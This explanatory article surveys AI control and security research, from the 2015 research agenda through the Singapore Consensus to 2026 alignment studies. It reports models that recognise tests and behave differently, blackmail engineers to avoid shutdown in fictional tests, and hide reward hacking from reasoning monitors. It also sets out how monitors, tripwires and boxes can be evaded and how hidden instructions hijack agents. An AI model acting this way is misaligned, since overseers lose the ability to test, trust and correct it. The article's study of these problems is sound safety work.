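# Control and Security as Long-Term Priorities in Research on Advanced AI

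## The 2015 research agenda and its successors

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, including unintended harm. Some of it concerns systems already in use, and the rest concerns future systems that may match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Two problems with such future systems have had special attention for more than a decade. One is control, the ability of people to monitor, correct, redirect or stop an AI system after it has begun to operate. The other is security, which ordinarily means preventing intentional manipulation or theft by unauthorised parties. With advanced systems, it also means guarding against attacks by the system itself.

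Much of the vocabulary comes from two January 2015 documents, an open letter and a longer paper with the same title. The paper divides research on safe and beneficial AI into short-term and long-term priorities.

### The letter and the paper

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, held its first conference in Puerto Rico over the first weekend of 2015. It circulated a draft letter among the attendees and published it on 12 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mild in tone. Its signatories agree that AI research is progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge, and that researchers should try to make systems beneficial as well as capable. Its firmest words are "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention human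 extinction or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work.

More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time the paper reached print, and the institute now counts 11,251 signatories. They include the three co-founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun (then head of Facebook's AI laboratory), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Headlines focused on two other signatories, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, sought common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a threat to human existence and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. Because both camps signed, a signature is good evidence of support for safety research in general but rather weak evidence of worry about the long term.

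*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the details. A version accompanied the letter, and *AI Magazine* printed the article in 2015; the freely available copy is dated 2016. Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Daniel Dewey worked on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute. The paper deals mainly with agents, systems that perceive an environment and act in it.

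The short-term half of the paper covers economics (which jobs disappear, and when), law and ethics (who pays when a driverless car kills someone) and computer science. The long-term half covers only computer science, under the same four headings, but considers systems that would learn with roughly human breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of such systems being built is enough to justify some research now, and they compare this research to home insurance. They do not predict that anyone will build the systems.

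The 2015 agenda presents itself as a continuation of earlier efforts, the main one of which reached a less alarming conclusion. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field, convened a panel of leading researchers. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), describes three subgroups, which covered the pace of progress and control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but did not take the comparison far. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes and faced a moratorium on using it, whereas AI researchers were openly calling their own progress somewhat disappointing.

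The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and equally sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. It suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were, and favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Russell and colleagues quote this passage in their 2015 paper when they argue for long-term work on control, but they replace the words about loss of control with an ellipsis, which makes the panel seem less doubtful than it was.

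In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel had felt no great urgency, but reports that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributes this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Both chairs of the panel signed the 2015 letter.

### Four headings, two lists

The four headings are verification, validity, security and control, and each covers a different way a system can fail to do what people want.

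Verification means showing that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Such a proof shows that *if* the environment satisfies assumptions φ, *then* the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Validity ("Did I build the right system?") is the question of whether a system that meets its specification also avoids unwanted behaviour. It may not, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be a bad requirement. The paper gives an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. Because it can also empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Every proof about the robot could be sound, but the requirement was wrong because it rewarded collecting dirt rather than having a clean floor.

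In the list of short-term priorities, security concerns deliberate interference by outsiders. Control applies when verification, validity and security have failed, and Russell and colleagues summarize it as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

| Heading | Short-term list | Long-term list |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proofs that software, and designs assembled from checked components, satisfy formal constraints | The same for far larger systems; systems that modify or improve themselves; a theory linking formal specifications to physical events |
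| Validity | Faulty requirements and false assumptions; deciding what counts as good behaviour in each application | How learned concepts carry over to radically new settings; foundations of reasoning and decision; learning human values |
| Security | Exploitable software flaws; AI for detecting intrusions and malware; trust between networked systems | "Containers" for risky systems; defence against attacks from within the system |
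| Control | Human control of vehicles and weapons; handover between machine and driver | Systems that accept shutdown and repurposing; limits on the pursuit of resources; study of a possible intelligence explosion |

Some of the long-term entries continue the short-term ones on a larger scale, but the problem of self-modifying systems is new. A system might need to prove that an improved version of itself reasons correctly before replacing itself with that version. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The system therefore cannot, in the obvious way, prove the soundness of a successor that reasons at least as powerfully as it does. Russell and colleagues leave open whether there is a way around this obstacle and whether other methods of similar strength would face it too.

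Value learning is also new. For a system that acts across many domains, nobody can write out in advance everything people care about. Russell and colleagues give the law as an example. Translating it literally into a formula was far beyond the methods of the time, and a literal translation would work badly anyway, because legislators assume that humans with ordinary background values will interpret what they write. If a system is trained by reward instead, and is sufficiently capable, it may manipulate the reward signal rather than do the task. Russell and colleagues therefore suggest systems that infer what people want, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning, which draws on observations of what people do. Such work is now usually called alignment, which means making a system's behaviour and goals match what its makers or users intend.

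Control and security cover different problems in the short-term and long-term lists. Short-term control is largely about whether a human or the system is in charge, and when a system such as a self-driving car should return control to a human. Long-term control addresses the concern that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task once deactivated. Russell and colleagues want research on *corrigible* systems, which do not resist correction, repurposing or shutdown. Long-term security also treats the system itself as a possible threat, and it adds research on containment, which means running a system in an environment that restricts its access to the outside world. They suspect that containing an arbitrary system may prove prohibitively difficult, and that engineers might do better to design a system and its container together,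 so that each takes account of the other's weaknesses. They are undecided about how AI will affect defence against ordinary outside attacks. AI will make attacks more effective and systems more complex, but it may also harden software, and they think cryptography favours the defender.

Russell and colleagues do not rank the four headings. Control and security stand out because most of the new items in the long-term list fall under them, but being new does not make them priorities. The researchers propose containers for the case in which "the problems of validity and control are not solved", which makes containment a fallback. On that basis, a reader could argue for putting validity first.

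The institute wrote a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly for grant applicants. The survey uses the paper's headings but divides them more finely. It splits long-term security into software containment, hardware containment, "psychological" containment, tripwires that detect trouble and trigger a response, and methods for detecting an intent to deceive. Control has two parts, one on corrigibility and goals of limited scope and one on safe and unsafe designs for agents. But the chapter on validity, which discusses ethics and keeping a system's goals stable at length, is about as long as the one on control, so the survey supports a ranking no better than the paper does.

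### From Puerto Rico to Singapore

Ten years later, a much larger group attempted a similar exercise. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and many people concluded that agreement on AI safety had collapsed. Singapore's government convened another conference on 26 April, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies represented. Tegmark told Davies that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression" of disagreement. He, Russell and Bengio were on the planning committee for the Singapore conference, which partly explains its similarity to the 2015 agenda.

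The outcome, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), appeared on 8 May. The notice from Singapore's AI safety institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes it as a "living document" open to further comment. Contributors took part as individuals, so a researcher's participation does not commit their company to anything. The consensus is on which research is worthwhile, and some of that research lies in areas where companies and countries may compete. For certain items, such as risk thresholds and incident reporting, the contributors argue that rivals have an interest in sharing. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but pool safety information.

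The list has three pillars: risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment covers measuring how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying, building and verifying a system, so it includes both of the engineering questions from 2015. The Singapore list uses "validation" for what the 2015 agenda called "validity", and uses "validity" for whether a test measures what it should. Control is defined as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary.

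Control, which was one of four headings within computer science in 2015, is now one of the field's three pillars in the consensus. The pillar covers ordinary tools such as off-switches and procedures for human override, and has a separate part on the "AGI and ASI control problem". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can, and ASI is the consensus's term for superintelligence. This part concerns systems that might actively undermine attempts to control them. Corrigibility reappears in it, as does containment, which Russell and colleagues had placed under security.

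Security, unlike control, has no pillar of its own. Resistance to attack falls under development, protection against model theft comes up in the discussion of how outsiders can safely test a model, and containment, which now guards against thieves as well as the system itself, falls under control. The participants organised the list by the stages of a system's life, and security is needed at every stage, so its lack of a pillar does not show that they thought it less important. The pairing of control and security as long-term problems comes from the layout of the 2015 agenda, and later authors have not felt bound to follow it.

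A second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to a revision in July. The revision has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as of the American companies. Control remains a pillar, but societal resilience, formerly part of it, is now a fourth pillar. The control chapter is therefore narrower, covering the monitoring of running systems, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and using weaker or non-agentic AI to supervise stronger AI. Corrigibility and containment no longer have their own entries in that chapter. Confinement of agents now falls under development, and a companion volume on managing agents includes "interruptibility" among ten principles.

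The tone has changed more than the layout. In 2015, a system that worked against its overseers was a theoretical concern. The 2026 contributors treat behaviour that undermines control as a practical nuisance in safety testing, chiefly because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. They report broad agreement on which problems matter, but concede that they do not all agree on the order in which to tackle them.

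Part of what Russell and colleagues called the long term has since arrived. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). AI agents now write software and act on the web with little supervision, and the leading companies use their newest models to help build the next ones and check them for safety.

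## Robustness, and what separates near-term from long-term work

Some systems that the 2015 agenda treated as long-term are already in use, so dates no longer separate its near-term and long-term lists very well. The lists differ more clearly in how researchers argue that a system is safe. Much of the work on today's systems concerns robustness, which means behaving as intended despite errors, unfamiliar conditions or hostile inputs. Researchers predict how a system will behave in use from assumptions about its surroundings or from a sample of tests. Both kinds of prediction are harder to trust for more capable systems, and people disagree about how much of the existing work will still apply to those systems.

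### What a guarantee covers

The guarantee in the 2015 agenda is conditional (if φ holds of the environment, then ψ holds of the behaviour). If φ is false, the system may still do the right thing, but only by luck. Even when φ is true, the guarantee doesn't cover anything people wanted but left out of ψ.

The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again fails in the latter way. Suppose the floor holds 100 grams of dirt and the requirement is to collect as much dirt as possible in a day. A robot that cleans the floor once and stops has collected 100 grams. A robot that keeps emptying its container onto the floor has collected 200 grams after its second pass and 1,000 after its tenth. Only the dumping robot meets the requirement, so a careful verifier would have to reject the robot that the owner wanted. Researchers now call this behaviour reward hacking, which means earning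 a high score in a way that the designers did not intend.

Russell and colleagues prefer to require a clean floor, and under that requirement the robot gains nothing by dumping dirt. But the robot detects dirt only through its sensors, so the new guarantee requires adding to φ the assumption that the sensors indicate a clean floor only when the floor is clean. Dirt under a rug makes that assumption false. Replacing a bad requirement with a good one that depends on a fallible assumption is still progress, because an engineer can test the sensors.

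Both halves of the guarantee can also contribute to one failure. Suppose φ includes the assumption that every small object on the floor is rubbish, and someone drops an earring. The robot leaves the floor spotless, as ψ requires, but removes the earring along with the rubbish. Had φ been true, meeting ψ would have done no harm. Russell and colleagues allow for this mixed case, which means an engineer cannot tell from a bad outcome alone whether to repair the assumptions or the requirement.

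Conventional software has an advantage with φ, because φ describes a machine whose workings engineers already know. The 2015 agenda's main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Robots and cars operate in a world that their designers only partly understand. Engineers can prove that such a system acts correctly given the information it has, but they must still find out whether that information is true. No kind of system has an advantage with ψ. "Beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a system that meets ψ will be either, and programmers often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

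For systems that learn, statistics mostly takes the place of proof. Learning theory supplies bounds of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". In the simplest case, a system that fails with probability p on each independent trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n trials without a failure. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 clean trials a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Russell and colleagues warn that for realistic learning systems such bounds need prohibitively large samples, and that most of them assume independent draws from a single fixed distribution. This too is an assumption about the environment, in practice that conditions in use will resemble those in testing.

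Near-term robustness work tends to follow a routine. Engineers describe the conditions in which a system will operate, test it under those conditions, add to the description when something goes wrong, and issue a fix. This works even when there is much the engineers don't know, provided that tests reveal failures about as fast as users will encounter them and that there is time to fix what the tests missed.

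### Four meanings of "near-term"

A problem's timing is a poor guide to whether this routine can handle it. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers on AI ethics and society used the two labels and found that they mixed up four dimensions: how advanced the AI is (*capabilities*), how far ahead its effects lie (*impacts*), how well people understand the problem (*certainty*), and how large the harm could be (*extremity*). Some authors used a different dimension to define each label. Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

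All four dimensions are matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two readings of what "long-term" means, and certainty and extremity as reasons that people have for choosing one topic over another. The dimensions are related, since a researcher who wants to prevent the largest harms will often have to put up with speculative questions. They still come apart. The effect of today's algorithms on inequality several decades from now involves current capabilities and distant impacts, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think that the two-way split has led researchers to neglect questions of this sort. (They place their own work there, so they have an interest in the point.)

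Prunkl and Whittlestone also blame the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for debates in which people argue about different questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Oren Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on its coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem now. Andrew Ng's comparison of such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars is a different objection, because it concerns how certain the risk is.

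The four dimensions were meant for a broad field that includes law and sociology, but they also sort technical problems. Here are three.

| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car in fog | Current | Immediate | High; engineers can measure how far the sensors reach | A crash, or many if a whole fleet shares the fault |
| An agent hijacked by hidden instructions | Current | Immediate | The mechanism is familiar, the next attack is not | Depends on what the agent has permission to do |
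| A system that behaves well only when it thinks it is tested | Partly current; more serious as capability grows | Immediate for testers, lasting if people rely on false results | Good evidence that models recognise tests; little agreement on what they would do later | Limited today, possibly very large |

The car in fog is a near-term problem by every measure. Fog makes an assumption in φ false, such as that the cameras can see 100 metres ahead, and the car may then brake too late. Fog occurs regardless of the car's particular weaknesses, so trials on a foggy test track give a fair idea of the danger on a foggy road.

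The agent is hijacked when someone plants text in a web page or an email and the agent treats it as a command from its user. The assumption in φ is that nothing the agent reads will redirect it. An attacker searches for inputs that make this false, so a low failure rate on ordinary web pages is weak evidence that the agent is safe. This problem involves current systems and immediate harm, and the statistical argument already fails here. Security engineers have long dealt with such adversaries, and they test against the worst inputs they can find as well as typical ones.

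A system that behaves well only under test is a subject for both near-term and long-term work. Researchers can study the problem in existing models, but much of their concern is about later ones. Unlike in the hijacking case, where an outsider chooses when the system fails, the system's own behaviour depends on whether anyone is checking, and testers have no outside attacker to look for.

### What changes with capable systems

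The vacuum cleaner dumped dirt because doing so produced the highest score. A clumsy robot might never discover this trick. A system that is better at finding high-scoring actions will find more of the cases where the requirement differs from what the owner wants, and it will keep exploiting them as long as they raise its score. The failure rate then depends on how well the system searches, and a gap that almost never mattered by chance can matter all the time. Capable systems may also have reasons to resist correction whatever their task, which would make the problem worse, but the vacuum cleaner's behavior requires neither malice nor such a motive.

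Selection also weakens the common safety measure of combining several imperfect checks. Suppose each of two monitors misses one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, together they miss only one in 10,000. If both miss the same kind of action, together they still miss one in 100, and a system that learns to favour that kind of action can get past them more often. Adding monitors therefore helps mainly when they fail for different reasons, and engineers have to establish that they do.

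Tests can also underestimate how often a system fails if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a system would misbehave in one run out of ten, but recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves well in those. Testers will observe one failure in a thousand tests. More tests of the same kind will make them more confident of the wrong number, because the 3/n rule estimates how the system behaves in tests, and this system behaves differently in use.

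This has happened to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, often recognised that it was being tested, and it showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of one set of tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the tests. The 0% was clearly too reassuring, but the 8% is at best a rough guide to how the model would have behaved in real use, since interfering with a network's internals may change its behaviour in other ways.

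Models do not always write it down when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic has developed a tool in which one network describes a model's internal activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* gives results from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool found signs of test awareness more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote anything about being tested. The tool also found these signs about 4% of the time in ordinary use, so a result just above 5% means little. Test awareness is also different from misbehaviour, because a model might recognise a test and act as it would have anyway. But testers who look only for written remarks about testing will undercount how often models are aware of it.

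Reading what models write may become less informative in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team, which studies models' internal workings, expects to need methods that inspect those workings directly.

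The reliability a system needs depends on whether people can still correct it after a failure. If an ordinary product fails once in a thousand uses, a million uses produce about a thousand failures, some perhaps grave, and the maker corrects the design. If a single failure could end people's ability to make corrections, every use has to go well. Keeping the chance of even one such failure below 1% over a million uses requires a failure rate below one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 300 million representative trials without a failure.

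Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the same difficulty without the statistics. He calls situations where an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, but its good behaviour has to carry over to the dangerous ones. Checking directly whether it does would mean giving the system a real opportunity to go rogue and succeed.

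Developers can reverse most bad outputs of even a very capable model. Whether an error could make a system impossible to correct depends on what the system can access and what it is inclined to do. Existing technologies also cause irreversible harm. A fatal car crash is irreversible for its victims, for example, but the manufacturer can still recall the other cars.

### Whether near-term work carries over

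Someone who works on present-day systems can reply that none of this calls for a separate field. If training can make today's models honest and cooperative, the same methods, or even the same habits, may carry over to more capable models. This is a claim about generalisation, or how far training in one kind of situation affects behaviour in another, and researchers can test it on a small scale.

The most detailed test comes from Anthropic, which found in 2025 that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down when placed in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the training had encouraged this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had used chat conversations without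 tools. That training had worked well enough for chatbots but did not carry over to a model acting as an agent. The model also misbehaved more often when the fictional AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the name.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training predated the publication of the test scenarios. They measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train on near-copies of the test, using about 10,000 transcripts (around 30 million tokens, or word fragments) in which an AI declined a similar temptation. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about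 3%, and with 85 million tokens of this material it reached about 1%.

In a much less similar set of examples, a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice in an ordinary chat. Three million tokens of these examples brought the same improvement as the 85 million. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, and when the researchers left out that step, the rate went back up to 19%.

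On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of the models trained on near-copies of the test. Anthropic has seen something similar in its products. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, the model's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other respects, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Based on both results, Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can make the test unreliable while leaving most of the underlying fault in place.

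They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. A large enough set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat exercises also helped somewhat, even though the exercises did not need the tools.

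These results partly support the reply. Alignment training can carry over to quite different situations, and it seems to do so better when it teaches reasons as well as actions. But the situations were fictional tests, and most of the models were small or mid-sized by Anthropic's standards. Sonnet 4.5's clean record on other tests also depended partly on recognising that they were tests, which may explain some of its near-zero blackmail rate too. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, and they say the alignment of superintelligent models is unsolved.

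A study of a wider range of faults gives the reply more support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose them because success was measurable, so the study leaves out faults that people cannot yet recognise or measure.

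Bad behaviour can carry over as well, which is another reason to deal with minor faults early. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models that learned to game tasks where the harm was minor went on to game 78% of tasks where the harm was serious, up from 28%. After training only on tasks without oversight, models gamed tasks where doing so required evading oversight 50% of the time, up from 23%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models did not have to generalise much.

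Results on how far reward hacking spreads into other misconduct have been less consistent. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only* describes two of the main studies. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that had learned to hack their rewards in programming tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When Sid Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models in 2026, the models reliably learned to hack, but the wider misconduct appeared in only some runs and models. Researchers cannot yet predict with much confidence which minor faults will spread.

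Anthropic's later experience is also less encouraging than its May experiments. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the methods that had worked best after many attempts, but it suggests that good generalisation is still hard to achieve. Lindsey's team used to work mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks in full. It now works largely on research that could help within about 18 months, partly because Anthropic needs explanations of recent cases in which models attacked real computer systems. The team's time horizon is shorter, but the models it works on are more capable, so its new work is "near-term" on only some of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions.

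In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. These views are compatible if success so far comes from conditions that will not last, such as people being able to see what a model has done wrong.

Google has described a case in which that condition failed. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes an earlier, small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) reproduces the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in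 the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

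This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed in this way, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions here. The 26% rise may have come from the training in general, since the comparison does not show that the penalty caused it.

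## What it means to control an advanced AI system

Someone watching Google's training run could have stopped it at any time, but a count of suspicious words would have given them no reason to. Whether that amounts to control depends on the meaning of the word, which researchers use in at least five ways.

### Five meanings

In engineering, control means steering a process by feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Engineers call a process *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it to any desired state, and *observable* if its outputs are enough to work out its state. A process can have either property without the other. Training a model by reward also uses feedback, since an algorithm adjusts the model according to how well its behaviour scores. But unlike a room whose temperature is being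 measured, some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

For vehicles and weapons, the question is how closely a person takes part in each decision. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for approval before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Russell and colleagues mention both as ways of keeping "meaningful human control" and do not choose between them. Speed is a problem for both. Suppose an agent can take 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. With the reviewer in the loop, the agent can take only 120 actions an hour. With the reviewer on the loop, the agent keeps its speed, but 88% of its actions go unchecked. Russell and colleagues want research on how to direct human judgement to the decisions where it is most valuable.

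In both the 2015 agenda and the Singapore Consensus, control begins once the system exists. The 2015 agenda describes control as repairing a system that its builders got wrong, and the Singapore Consensus adds detecting the mistake.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes the "control problem" as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows things the other does not. In a commentary on the book carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent viewed, and the agent wants the fee and will never live in the house. An AI project has this problem twice, once between the sponsors and the engineers they hire, and once between the engineers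 and the AI. Bostrom's control problem is only the second of these. He thinks people must solve it before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they may be unable to restrain it.

Bostrom's term includes the choice of the system's goals, so it covers much of what others call alignment. A system that always did what its makers intended would solve Bostrom's problem, but it would fail the 2015 test if nobody could switch it off. A system with terrible goals would pass the 2015 test for as long as its off-switch worked.

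### Bostrom's eight methods

Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do regardless of its goals, and motivation selection, which shapes the goals so that the system needs no restraint. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reproduces his summary of four methods of each kind.

*Boxing* confines a system so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel that people have approved. An extreme version is a computer with no network connection that may answer typed questions only with "yes" or "no". The computer's room would need shielding to block radio waves, because a program might transmit signals by moving electrons in its own processor, a leak that designers could easily overlook. A clever system might also persuade its operators to let it out. Narrowing the channel makes persuasion harder but makes the system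 less useful.

*Incentive methods* arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. The economist Robin Hanson would rely on social institutions to do this. *Superintelligence 13*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his view that people trust their neighbours because shared institutions keep the peace among them, whether or not they share values, and that AIs could live under the same institutions.

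Bostrom's own most detailed proposal uses reward tokens, secret strings of numbers that the AI values above everything else and that its operators hand over one at a time. Suppose the tokens are worth 100 points to the AI in total, with 99 for the next one, 0.99 for the one after it, and so on, so that all later tokens total 1 point. Suppose also that the AI believes it has a better than 99% chance of getting the next token if it cooperates, and at most a 98% chance if it defects. Defecting then loses it at least 0.99 points on average from the next token. Even if defecting secured every later token, the AI would gain at most 1 point from them, minus whatever it would have received later by cooperating. Defecting therefore lowers the AI's expected reward unless it expects almost nothing from future cooperation.

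This calculation holds only if the AI has those beliefs. It might doubt that its operators will keep their promises or stay in charge, and so take precautions that endanger them. The operators may also be unable to tell whether its work has earned a token.

*Stunting* weakens the system itself, for example by running it on slow hardware or giving it data on only one subject, such as peptide chemistry. It has to make the system safe without reducing it to an ordinary program, and a capable system might still infer a lot about the wider world from a few facts. *Tripwires* are tests, sometimes secret, that shut the system down when they detect danger. They can look for attempts to escape a box, sudden gains in ability, or changes in how the system represents its goals. Developers may lose patience with tripwires that keep halting their work, and a system that recognises the tests can avoid setting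 them off.

The simplest form of motivation selection is *direct specification*, in which programmers write the goals or rules into the system. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the standard example, and Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) how the first law could go wrong. A robot forbidden to let people come to harm through inaction might put everyone into an artificial coma. A programmer can add a rule against comas, but nobody can list every such case in advance.

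*Domesticity* makes the task easier by limiting the system's goals to acting on a small scale in a narrow setting. The usual example is an oracle, whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. Even an oracle might try to acquire vast resources to be sure of its answers, so its makers would still have to define "small scale" to match what they mean by it.

*Indirect normativity* gives the system a procedure for deciding what to value, such as doing what people would have wanted after thinking about it carefully. An error in the procedure could be as serious as an error in the values. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, proposes a more modest standard: the AI should do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. They are dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their opinions. Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates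 the difficulty, because an AI that was good at manipulating people would have to understand their morals, and he sees no great technical obstacle to making it follow them. He was right about understanding, since language models now discuss ethics fluently. But some of the same models used blackmail in tests with fictional scenarios, so getting them to act on what they understand is a separate problem.

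*Augmentation* starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a person's, and makes it more intelligent. It cannot be used if superintelligence is built from scratch, and the process could magnify the mind's flaws or corrupt its good motives.

Kaindl and Ferdigg, who study how engineers specify what software must do, think their field can probably already handle capability control, because engineers can write the limits down as constraints. They expect motivation selection to be much harder, because existing theory covers the goals of the people who want a system, but not goals the system forms while running.

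### A temporary measure and a second line of defence

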